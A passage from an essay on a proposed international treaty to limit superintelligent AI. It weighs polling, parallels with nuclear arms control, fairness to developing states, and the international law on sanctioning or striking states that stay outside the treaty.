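The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council the day after Trump's speech, and Roytburg expected them to ask for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted. An elected president was refusing oversight that two unelected executives favoured, which seems to weaken the claim that a treaty would be more democratic. But Americans did not elect Trump mainly for his views on superintelligence, and polls suggest that many of them disagree with him.

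Four surveys from 2025 covered different parts of the question. The Future of Life Institute asked Americans when, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI. In a poll for ControlAI, YouGov asked British adults about a ban. Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI.

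| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favoured fast development without regulation |
| YouGov | 2,344 British adults | 60% would ban the development of AI smarter than humans; 87% would make developers prove that systems are safe before release |
| Gallup | 3,128 American adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly; 9% preferred speed |
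| Pew | Adults in 25 countries | In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China |

These results make it hard to argue that the American or British public has agreed to a race. They are much weaker evidence about which treaty people would accept. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superintelligence after proof of safety, and a strict audit could satisfy the second group. The YouGov respondents also liked proof of safety considerably more than a ban.

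Two of the surveys came from organisations that campaign for prohibition, and none of the four described what a treaty would involve. Someone who supports banning superintelligence in the abstract might change their mind on learning that foreign inspectors would read a local university's code, or that a cancer drug might arrive ten years later. Opinions may also have changed since the break-in of 2026. More polling could fix some of these problems, but polls would still not amount to consent, because only a government can bind a state and a majority of Americans cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in Lusaka.

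The Pew figures are a problem for the design by Scher and colleagues, because respondents trusted the US and Chinese governments least, and those two would run its council. Pew asked about regulating the use of AI rather than its development, but people seem unlikely to trust the two governments more with development, which is the bigger decision.

### The nuclear bargain

In February 2026 Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that policies focused on safety and speculative risks entrench the companies that are already ahead and keep developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). Most of those companies are American, which makes this an odd complaint from an American official. In the UN debate, Kratsios offered allies and trade partners help in building "sovereign" AI on American technology, but CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on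 AI Governance Reveals* describes the export programme's aim as continued American dominance. A country has limited control over its AI if Washington can cut off the chips it runs on. Still, Kratsios is right that limits can protect whoever is already ahead, and the nuclear treaty is the best-known example.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other parties had to let inspectors check that they acquired none. Besides the promise of talks on disarmament, they got recognition of an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a commitment from states with the technology to share it.

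States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise not to build them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Iraq and Libya cheated, but neither built a weapon.

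The promise of peaceful nuclear technology has worked less well. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fund for technical cooperation aims to raise roughly €100 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, an average of less than €1 million each. It pays for useful work such as radiotherapy and crop research, but it has not made nuclear power common in poor countries. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers also agreed to trade with India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so India got access to technology that other countries had been promised for signing.

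Disarmament is the promise that non-nuclear states complain about most. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but mainly through deals between Washington and Moscow. China's arsenal is growing, and all nine nuclear states are modernising theirs. The Marshall Islands could not get a court to rule on whether nuclear states had broken the duty to disarm.

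The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bound non-nuclear states more firmly than nuclear states. Non-nuclear states accepted inspections, while nuclear states accepted a duty to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline and no one to check compliance. States without frontier AI should therefore be wary of a treaty that limits them immediately but lets the leading AI states make their concessions later.

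### What an AI treaty would owe the states behind

The draft by Scher and colleagues is in one respect fairer than the nuclear treaty, because its cap applies to the United States as much as to Zambia. But a equal cap would preserve the American and Chinese lead, because companies in those countries would keep the models they had already trained above the cap, along with their engineers and most of the chips. Zambia would give up little that it could do today, while France, South Korea or India would lose a realistic chance of catching up.

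The nuclear bargain cannot be copied directly for AI. Suppliers can share power reactors while withholding the equipment to make bomb material, but the chips that run a hospital's AI system can also help to train a dangerous model, and anyone who receives a model's parameters can modify it. The closest nuclear parallel is uranium enrichment, which can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan so that countries can count on a supply without enriching uranium themselves. An AI version could guarantee every party the use of capable models and computing power in supervised data centres, but the guarantee would be worth having only if no single government could cut off access in a dispute.

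Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) give the benefits of AI the same standing as safety in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They propose a framework convention with separate protocols, including ones on access to AI, global public goods and sharing the income from AI. They expect markets to fail in a different way in each case: poor people will not get AI tools (37% of people in Africa use the internet, against 91% in Europe), nobody will find it profitable to use AI for things the whole world needs, such as vaccines, and most of the gains will go to whoever owns the best systems.

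They want rich states to commit to sharing before the gains arrive, because it is easier to promise money you don't yet have. They cite the example of the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies donate profits above some very high level, such as 1% of world output. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. The clause would pay out only if AI succeeded on an enormous scale, which a strict cap is meant to postpone. States that accept a long halt would need compensation from another source.

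Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on access to chips instead of money. He proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, access and benefit-sharing while also checking that states supervise their developers. Under a second agreement, only states that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. He expects this to be enforceable because many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under supplier controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

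| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states behind accept | No nuclear weapons, with inspections | Licensing of higher-risk AI, and no very high-risk AI outside a joint laboratory | Approved national regulation of frontier AI |
| What they receive | Peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament | Access to AI, public goods and a share of income, under protocols not yet written | The right to import advanced chips, and some sharing of benefits |
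| What the leaders give up | Nothing by a fixed date | Private development of the riskiest systems | Unsupervised training, though a group led by the United States might do the frontier work |
| Main weakness | Nobody enforces the leaders' promise | Nobody has agreed to pay | A right to buy chips helps only those who can afford them |

Belfield's chip agreement would give India or Brazil a good reason to join, but it offers Zambia less, because a country with the right to import chips must still pay for them and for the electricity they use. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together. He estimates that by 2030 one training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. A joint project might be more legitimate than a private company, but countries outside the alliance would see it much as they see the five nuclear powers.

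Money can be part of such a bargain. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra years to comply, and richer countries have paid more than $4 billion since 1991 to help them replace the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That is a small amount compared with what AI companies now spend. A similar fund for AI could pay for computing time, connections and training in countries that accept limits, starting on the day the limits take effect.

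### What other governments have asked for

China's representative in the 2025 debate, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted AI to stay under human control and the UN to play the central role in governing it. He promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. He also attacked technological barriers such as the cutting of supply chains, clearly meaning American export controls, so China would probably resist Belfield's agreement, which builds on those controls. Ma did not call for a limit on how capable AI may become.

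Speakers from Africa mainly feared being left out. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its data storage and processing capacity, and that it refuses to be a testing ground for other countries' technology. Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism. Sierra Leone's foreign minister came closest to arguing for a treaty, calling for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do with so much power.

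Pakistan's defence minister wanted developing countries to have access and a voice, and said AI must not become a technological monopoly or a tool of coercion. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework with equal access and independent audits. A year later, speaking just before Trump, Brazil's President Lula called for regulating AI and large technology companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

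These governments wanted international rules that they had helped to write and that included access to the technology. None of them endorsed a cap on training, and several were talking mostly about weapons and disinformation, but their statements do not support the view that developing countries regard international rules as a plot to hold them back. A treaty that offered only safety, or access on terms set by the United States, would disappoint them.

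### A body with the power to stop everyone

Kratsios's warning about tyranny deserves an answer even from people who think he underrates the danger of AI. An organisation that can halt any training run in the world could favour one country's companies or suppress research that embarrasses its members. The UN's record gives some grounds for concern. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used a UN weapons inspection mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In 2002 the United States got José Bustani, the head of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, voted out of his post (48 to 7, with 43 abstentions).

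One safeguard is a narrow mandate. Inspectors who may only count chips and check training runs have little power to abuse, and the treaty could forbid them to pass on anything else they learn. But better methods may let people train powerful models on a few chips, and the parties will then be tempted to extend the mandate to algorithms and to the researchers who invent them. Scher and colleagues would already extend it that far.

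A narrow mandate should also keep the body from building what it regulates. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would allow very high-risk AI only in an international laboratory, which would revive Locke's worry about an unchecked ruler, though they would separate the laboratory from the political council, the scientific commission, the compliance monitoring agency and the dispute settlement mechanism. Belfield's agency would both promote and regulate AI. The United States Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it had been too lenient with the industry it promoted.

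Voting rules help determine who can capture the treaty's governing body. The Stimson Center notes that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and a council of two AI powers might become just as outdated. But if every country had one vote, states with no frontier developers could outvote the states whose developers would have to stop. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise in which tightening its controls by vote requires the agreement of two thirds of the parties, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of those without.

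That would protect each group from the other, but it would not settle what happens when they disagree. A deadlock favours the companies if training may go ahead unless the body objects, and works as a ban if training needs the body's approval. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and each side independently makes the wrong call one time in ten. Both would approve a dangerous run only 1% of the time, but at least one would refuse a safe run 19% of the time. That is a heavy burden to put on a university in Nairobi for the sake of safety, and either government could refuse a run to hurt a competitor and pass it off as an honest mistake.

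Independent review could catch some of these refusals. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets without letting him see the evidence. The EU's highest court struck down the European measures against him in 2008, and the UN then appointed an ombudsperson to hear such complaints. From the beginning, any developer that the AI body stops should have a right to written reasons and an appeal. Appeals are slow, though. Bustani won a case over his dismissal in 2003, but by then someone else had his job. Much of the evidence in an AI case would also be secret.

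An expiry date gives weaker states something to bargain with. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years ran out in 1995, its parties made it permanent, partly in return for new promises on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear powers have largely not kept those promises, and non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. An AI treaty could keep its limits in force but put expiry dates on other things, such as the budget of the treaty's governing body, its leaders' terms and any emergency powers. The body would then regularly need the consent of both weaker and stronger states.

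Even a well-designed body could go wrong, so it matters who controls the police who enforce its orders. If national governments are responsible for closing data centres, they would soon ignore the orders of an agency that abused its position. This arrangement also lets a powerful government ignore a justified order.

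## Whether states that refuse may be compelled

A state that never joined a treaty, unlike a member that ignores its inspectors, has broken no promise, but its AI project could kill people in every member country. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to explain what its members may do to a state that stays out. The strictest drafts would let members bomb that state's data centres as a last resort.

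### How a rule can bind a state that never agreed to it

Under article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. Such a state can accept a particular obligation in writing without joining.

A limit on AI training could bind non-parties through customary law if states generally came to treat it as law. That could take decades, and a state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming is usually not bound by it. The United States, Britain and France have already said that they will not accept the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as customary law.

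Every state also owes certain duties to all other states, such as the duty not to commit genocide. Owing a duty to all states lets more of them complain about a breach, but it doesn't create the duty. The duty not to harm other states binds states that haven't joined a treaty, but it requires them to take care and doesn't cap computing power.

The quickest way to compel a state that refuses is through the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can order sanctions or military action if it finds a threat to international peace, and every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. The threat does not have to be a weapon. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to peace.

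The UN Security Council normally uses its Chapter VII powers against a particular country or crisis, but in *Resolution 1540* (2004) it used them to make general rules for every state. Governments must not help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw attempts to obtain them and control exports of related materials. A similar resolution on AI could require every country to license large training runs and track its chips.

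Resolution 1540 is a narrow precedent. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so if an AI resolution used the same definition, a government could try to exempt a company by taking over its project. Resolution 1540 also left the rights and obligations of parties to existing weapons treaties unchanged, and it did not require India or Pakistan to give up their nuclear weapons.

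Both countries objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned its right to tell states what laws to pass, according to the United Nations account of the debate. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, added that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the right one to oversee disarmament, RFE/RL reported. Pakistan had an interest in objecting, because it had just admitted that the father of its nuclear programme was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts abroad. It still voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

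Akram's point about the veto applies even more strongly to AI. The Council could bind Zambia within days, but the United States and China can each block any resolution, including one about its own companies, so the Council cannot compel the countries that matter most unless they agree. If both accepted a limit and the other three permanent members did not veto it, no state could lawfully refuse it.

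### Refusing chips and trade

Suppose a country outside the treaty starts training a system with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. It already owns 100,000 H100 chips, so the run will take about four months at full capacity.

The mildest response to a state that refuses is to stop selling it chips, cloud computing and repairs. A state may generally choose its trading partners, unless it has promised otherwise. In 1985 the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the next year that the embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervening in other countries' affairs, but did violate a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries.

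World Trade Organization rules, which bind most countries, restrict export bans but allow exceptions for essential security interests. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could check whether a government claiming the exception really faced an emergency. The United States insists that each government decides this for itself. An embargo against the country in the example would probably be defensible, because the parties could point to a specific project they considered a threat to their survival.

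A chip embargo could be very effective if it began early enough. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make the main processors for the world's AI chips. But an embargo could not stop this run, because the country already has the chips. Wider sanctions might hurt its economy without changing its policy within four months.

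Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict chip sales to countries outside a treaty even before those countries did anything dangerous. The website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties. Parties would also need an international agency's approval to sell non-parties other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. That includes the processors in most phones and laptops, so a country with no interest in superintelligence could have trouble buying ordinary computers. This would be hard to justify as a response to danger and would mainly be a way to make countries join.

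### Countermeasures

Some sanctions would break the sanctioning state's own obligations, for instance by suspending a trade agreement that has no security exception. They may still be lawful as countermeasures, but only against a state that has itself broken international law. The sanctioning state must normally ask that state to stop first. The countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force.

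A state that has not joined the treaty does not break it by exceeding its limit. To justify compelling that state, the others would have to show that it violated a rule that binds it anyway, such as the duty not to harm other states. They would have a fair case if the state had assessed none of the risks and refused to answer questions, but a weaker one if it had published a serious safety assessment that they found unconvincing. If they compelled a state that had violated no such rule, they would be breaking the law themselves.

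Hacking the project could also qualify if it stayed below the level of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, was a use of force because it physically destroyed centrifuges. Corrupting a training run might not count as force.

### Force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Apart from force that the Security Council authorises, the Charter's main exception is article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how long a state has to wait:

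| View | When a state may strike | Strike on the 10²⁷ run |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Once an armed attack has begun | Unlawful |
| Anticipatory | When an armed attack is imminent | Unlawful, unless the country is about to attack with the system |
| Preventive | Before a growing threat becomes imminent | Perhaps lawful, if the country plans to attack with the system later |

The classic test of imminence comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". In 2017 the British government adopted a more flexible test, which also considers how probable and how large an attack would be, and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. The British test would help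 states that had to act before a training run finished.

Preventive strikes have much less legal support. When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2002 the United States claimed a broader right to act against emerging threats, and in June 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) warned that such strikes encourage states to use pre-emption to dominate others, and that Iran was threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

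The country in the example may not intend to attack anyone, which is a more basic difficulty than timing. If it lost control of its AI system, its own people would die too. A reckless experiment would not justify force even under the standard of an early commentator quoted in *JUSTICE*, who would allow force against mere preparations but requires conduct from which "an intention to attack may reasonably be apprehended".

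The plea of necessity fits accidents better. It can excuse a state for breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside British waters, to burn the oil, and no government protested.

Hungary made the same plea in its case about the Danube dams. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea but accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Someone convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone could use this reasoning, but not someone who puts the risk at 10%.

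A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the peril, which would weaken the plea for the United States and China, whose companies developed much of the technology. Nor can necessity excuse aggression, and bombing a working data centre in another country is much closer to aggression than bombing an abandoned tanker. Without the Council's approval, a strike on the 10²⁷ run would be unlawful on most readings.

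The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. A treaty is also void if a state consents to it because of an unlawful threat or use of force, so the parties could not make an outsider a valid member by attacking or threatening it. Economic pressure does not normally make a treaty void.

### What the drafts would allow

Both the treaty on the book's website and the version by Scher and colleagues contain an Article XII on "Protective Actions". It allows any party to act against a state, whether or not that state has joined the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence or intends to do so imminently. The permitted measures include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

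Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may not use an attack to take territory or change a government. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and they must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

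The Executive Council reviews each action, but the attacker does not need its permission. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China decide by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself. The book's version has 15 members who decide by majority. A state that leaves the treaty must give up its large chip clusters and remains subject to protective actions.

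The parties also promise not to retaliate against a proper protective action or treat it as aggression, but that promise doesn't bind a country that never signed. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum copy of a 2023 article by Yudkowsky, knew of no treaty that allowed force against an outsider that hadn't attacked first. The commenter thought Israel's strike on Osirak was a poor precedent because it was unlawful, but still the right decision.

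The book's draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the main limit. A non-party that trained a similar model for its schools could become a target under the draft's terms, though an attack on it would hardly be proportionate.

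The drafters allow force mainly because they expect extinction otherwise. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a government that understood this would want to join, so only one that misjudged the danger would need deterring.

They also think an explicit threat makes war less likely. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from unpredictable violence. He cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he misread polite British warnings. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, Yudkowsky would have diplomats say plainly that other countries would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He would carry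 out the threat even though North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs, because he doubts it would use them.

### Whose judgement counts

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a government that sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble. They consider the government's odds badly wrong, but 5% was the median answer AI researchers gave in 2023, so such a government could cite expert opinion.

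This does not give it a right to go ahead. A driver who feels sober may still be drunk, and the police don't need the driver's agreement to take away the keys. People accept this partly because the police have to justify themselves to a court. Under article XII, the country that decides to attack may be the target's main rival, and the review comes afterwards.

A fair test is whether the drafters' own governments would accept the rule if another state used it against them. If Chinese officials sincerely concluded that a training run in California would probably kill everyone, and the American government disagreed, few Americans would accept that China could then bomb the site. If they think China should have to convince somebody else first, then the United States must also do so before it attacks.

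Intelligence agencies also make mistakes, as they did about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Suppose that one in 100 suspicious sites hides a superintelligence project, and that analysts flag 90% of the real projects but also 5% of the harmless sites. About 85% of the flagged sites would then be harmless. A suspected state should have a chance to clear itself by letting neutral inspectors in before anyone uses force, unless there is no time.

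### How much danger would justify an attack

The table shows how high the risk of a project killing all 8.2 billion people would have to be for an attack on it to save more lives, on average, than it took. The figures for war are assumptions.

| Target and cost of attacking it | If the attack always prevents the catastrophe | If it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons; 100 people die | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 41 million |
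| Small nuclear arsenal; 10% chance of a war that kills 10 million | 0.012% | 0.024% |
| Large nuclear arsenal; 10% chance of a war that kills 5 billion | 6.1% | 12.2% |

This calculation can't be the whole test because, in the first row, it would justify bombing a foreign laboratory over a risk far smaller than the three in a million that Compton would accept for the first atomic test. The people in the building also have a right not to be killed, and many of them, such as cleaners and guards, have little to do with the danger. Before attacking, a country should have strong evidence of a substantial risk, well above the break-even point.

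The last row is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce the treaty against the United States or China. The researchers' 5% is below the threshold, and it covers AI as a whole, so the risk from any one training run would usually be much lower. Someone who agrees with MIRI that catastrophe is the most likely outcome would still find an attack worthwhile. How dangerous people think superintelligence is therefore affects their view of force much more than their view of audits.

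A threat that works kills no one, so it may be worth making even when carrying it out would be terrible. Suppose an outsider with a large nuclear arsenal has a 20% chance of starting a project that carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, for an overall risk of 2%. Suppose also that a threat of attack cuts the chance that it starts the project to 5%. If it starts anyway, the parties attack, which stops the project nine times in ten but has a 10% chance of causing the war in the last row. If that war counts as about three fifths as bad as extinction, the total risk falls to 0.35%.

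If the project had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the threat would raise the risk from 0.2% to 0.31%, even though it deterred three projects out of four. The threat could also push a determined government to hide its work. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq greatly expanded its secret effort to build a bomb.

These numbers support threatening force only against very dangerous projects, and only if the threat has a good chance of working. They do not support attacking a country just for passing 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty could reserve force for much larger projects whose owners refuse inspection, and require approval by the Security Council or, if a veto blocked it, by a broad majority of the parties. The parties' approval would not make an attack lawful, but requiring it would give some protection against one government's mistake or ambition.

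### Whether staying out wrongs anyone

The legal argument rests on a moral one about whether a state that refuses to join wrongs the others or only turns down an offer. Zambia would endanger nobody by staying out, because it has no frontier AI. The country running the 10²⁷ project does endanger people abroad, and would do so even without a treaty. Its wrong is imposing that risk, so others have a complaint against the project whether or not they have one about the refusal to sign.

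One might reply that Zambia is still a free rider if other states give up better AI and it enjoys the safety without sharing the burden. Nozick answered this kind of argument with an example in which neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day each. He argued that someone who has enjoyed listening does not have to give up a day when their turn comes, because they never agreed to the scheme. By the same reasoning, the parties could not require Zambia to share the burden just because it benefits from the safety.

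Nozick's answer does not help the country with the dangerous project, because others are asking it not to expose them to a risk of death, rather than to pay for a benefit. Kant would let people force a neighbour to join them under a common law, but he did not think states could do the same to each other. A treaty that two governments could rewrite would also hardly be a common law.

A state might therefore reject unfair terms and still owe others protection from its AI. It could meet that duty by agreeing in writing to inspections without joining the treaty, or by keeping to limits that were just as safe. The parties would then have no good reason to punish it, but under the book's draft they would still deny it AI chips, because the ban applies to any state outside the treaty, however it behaves.
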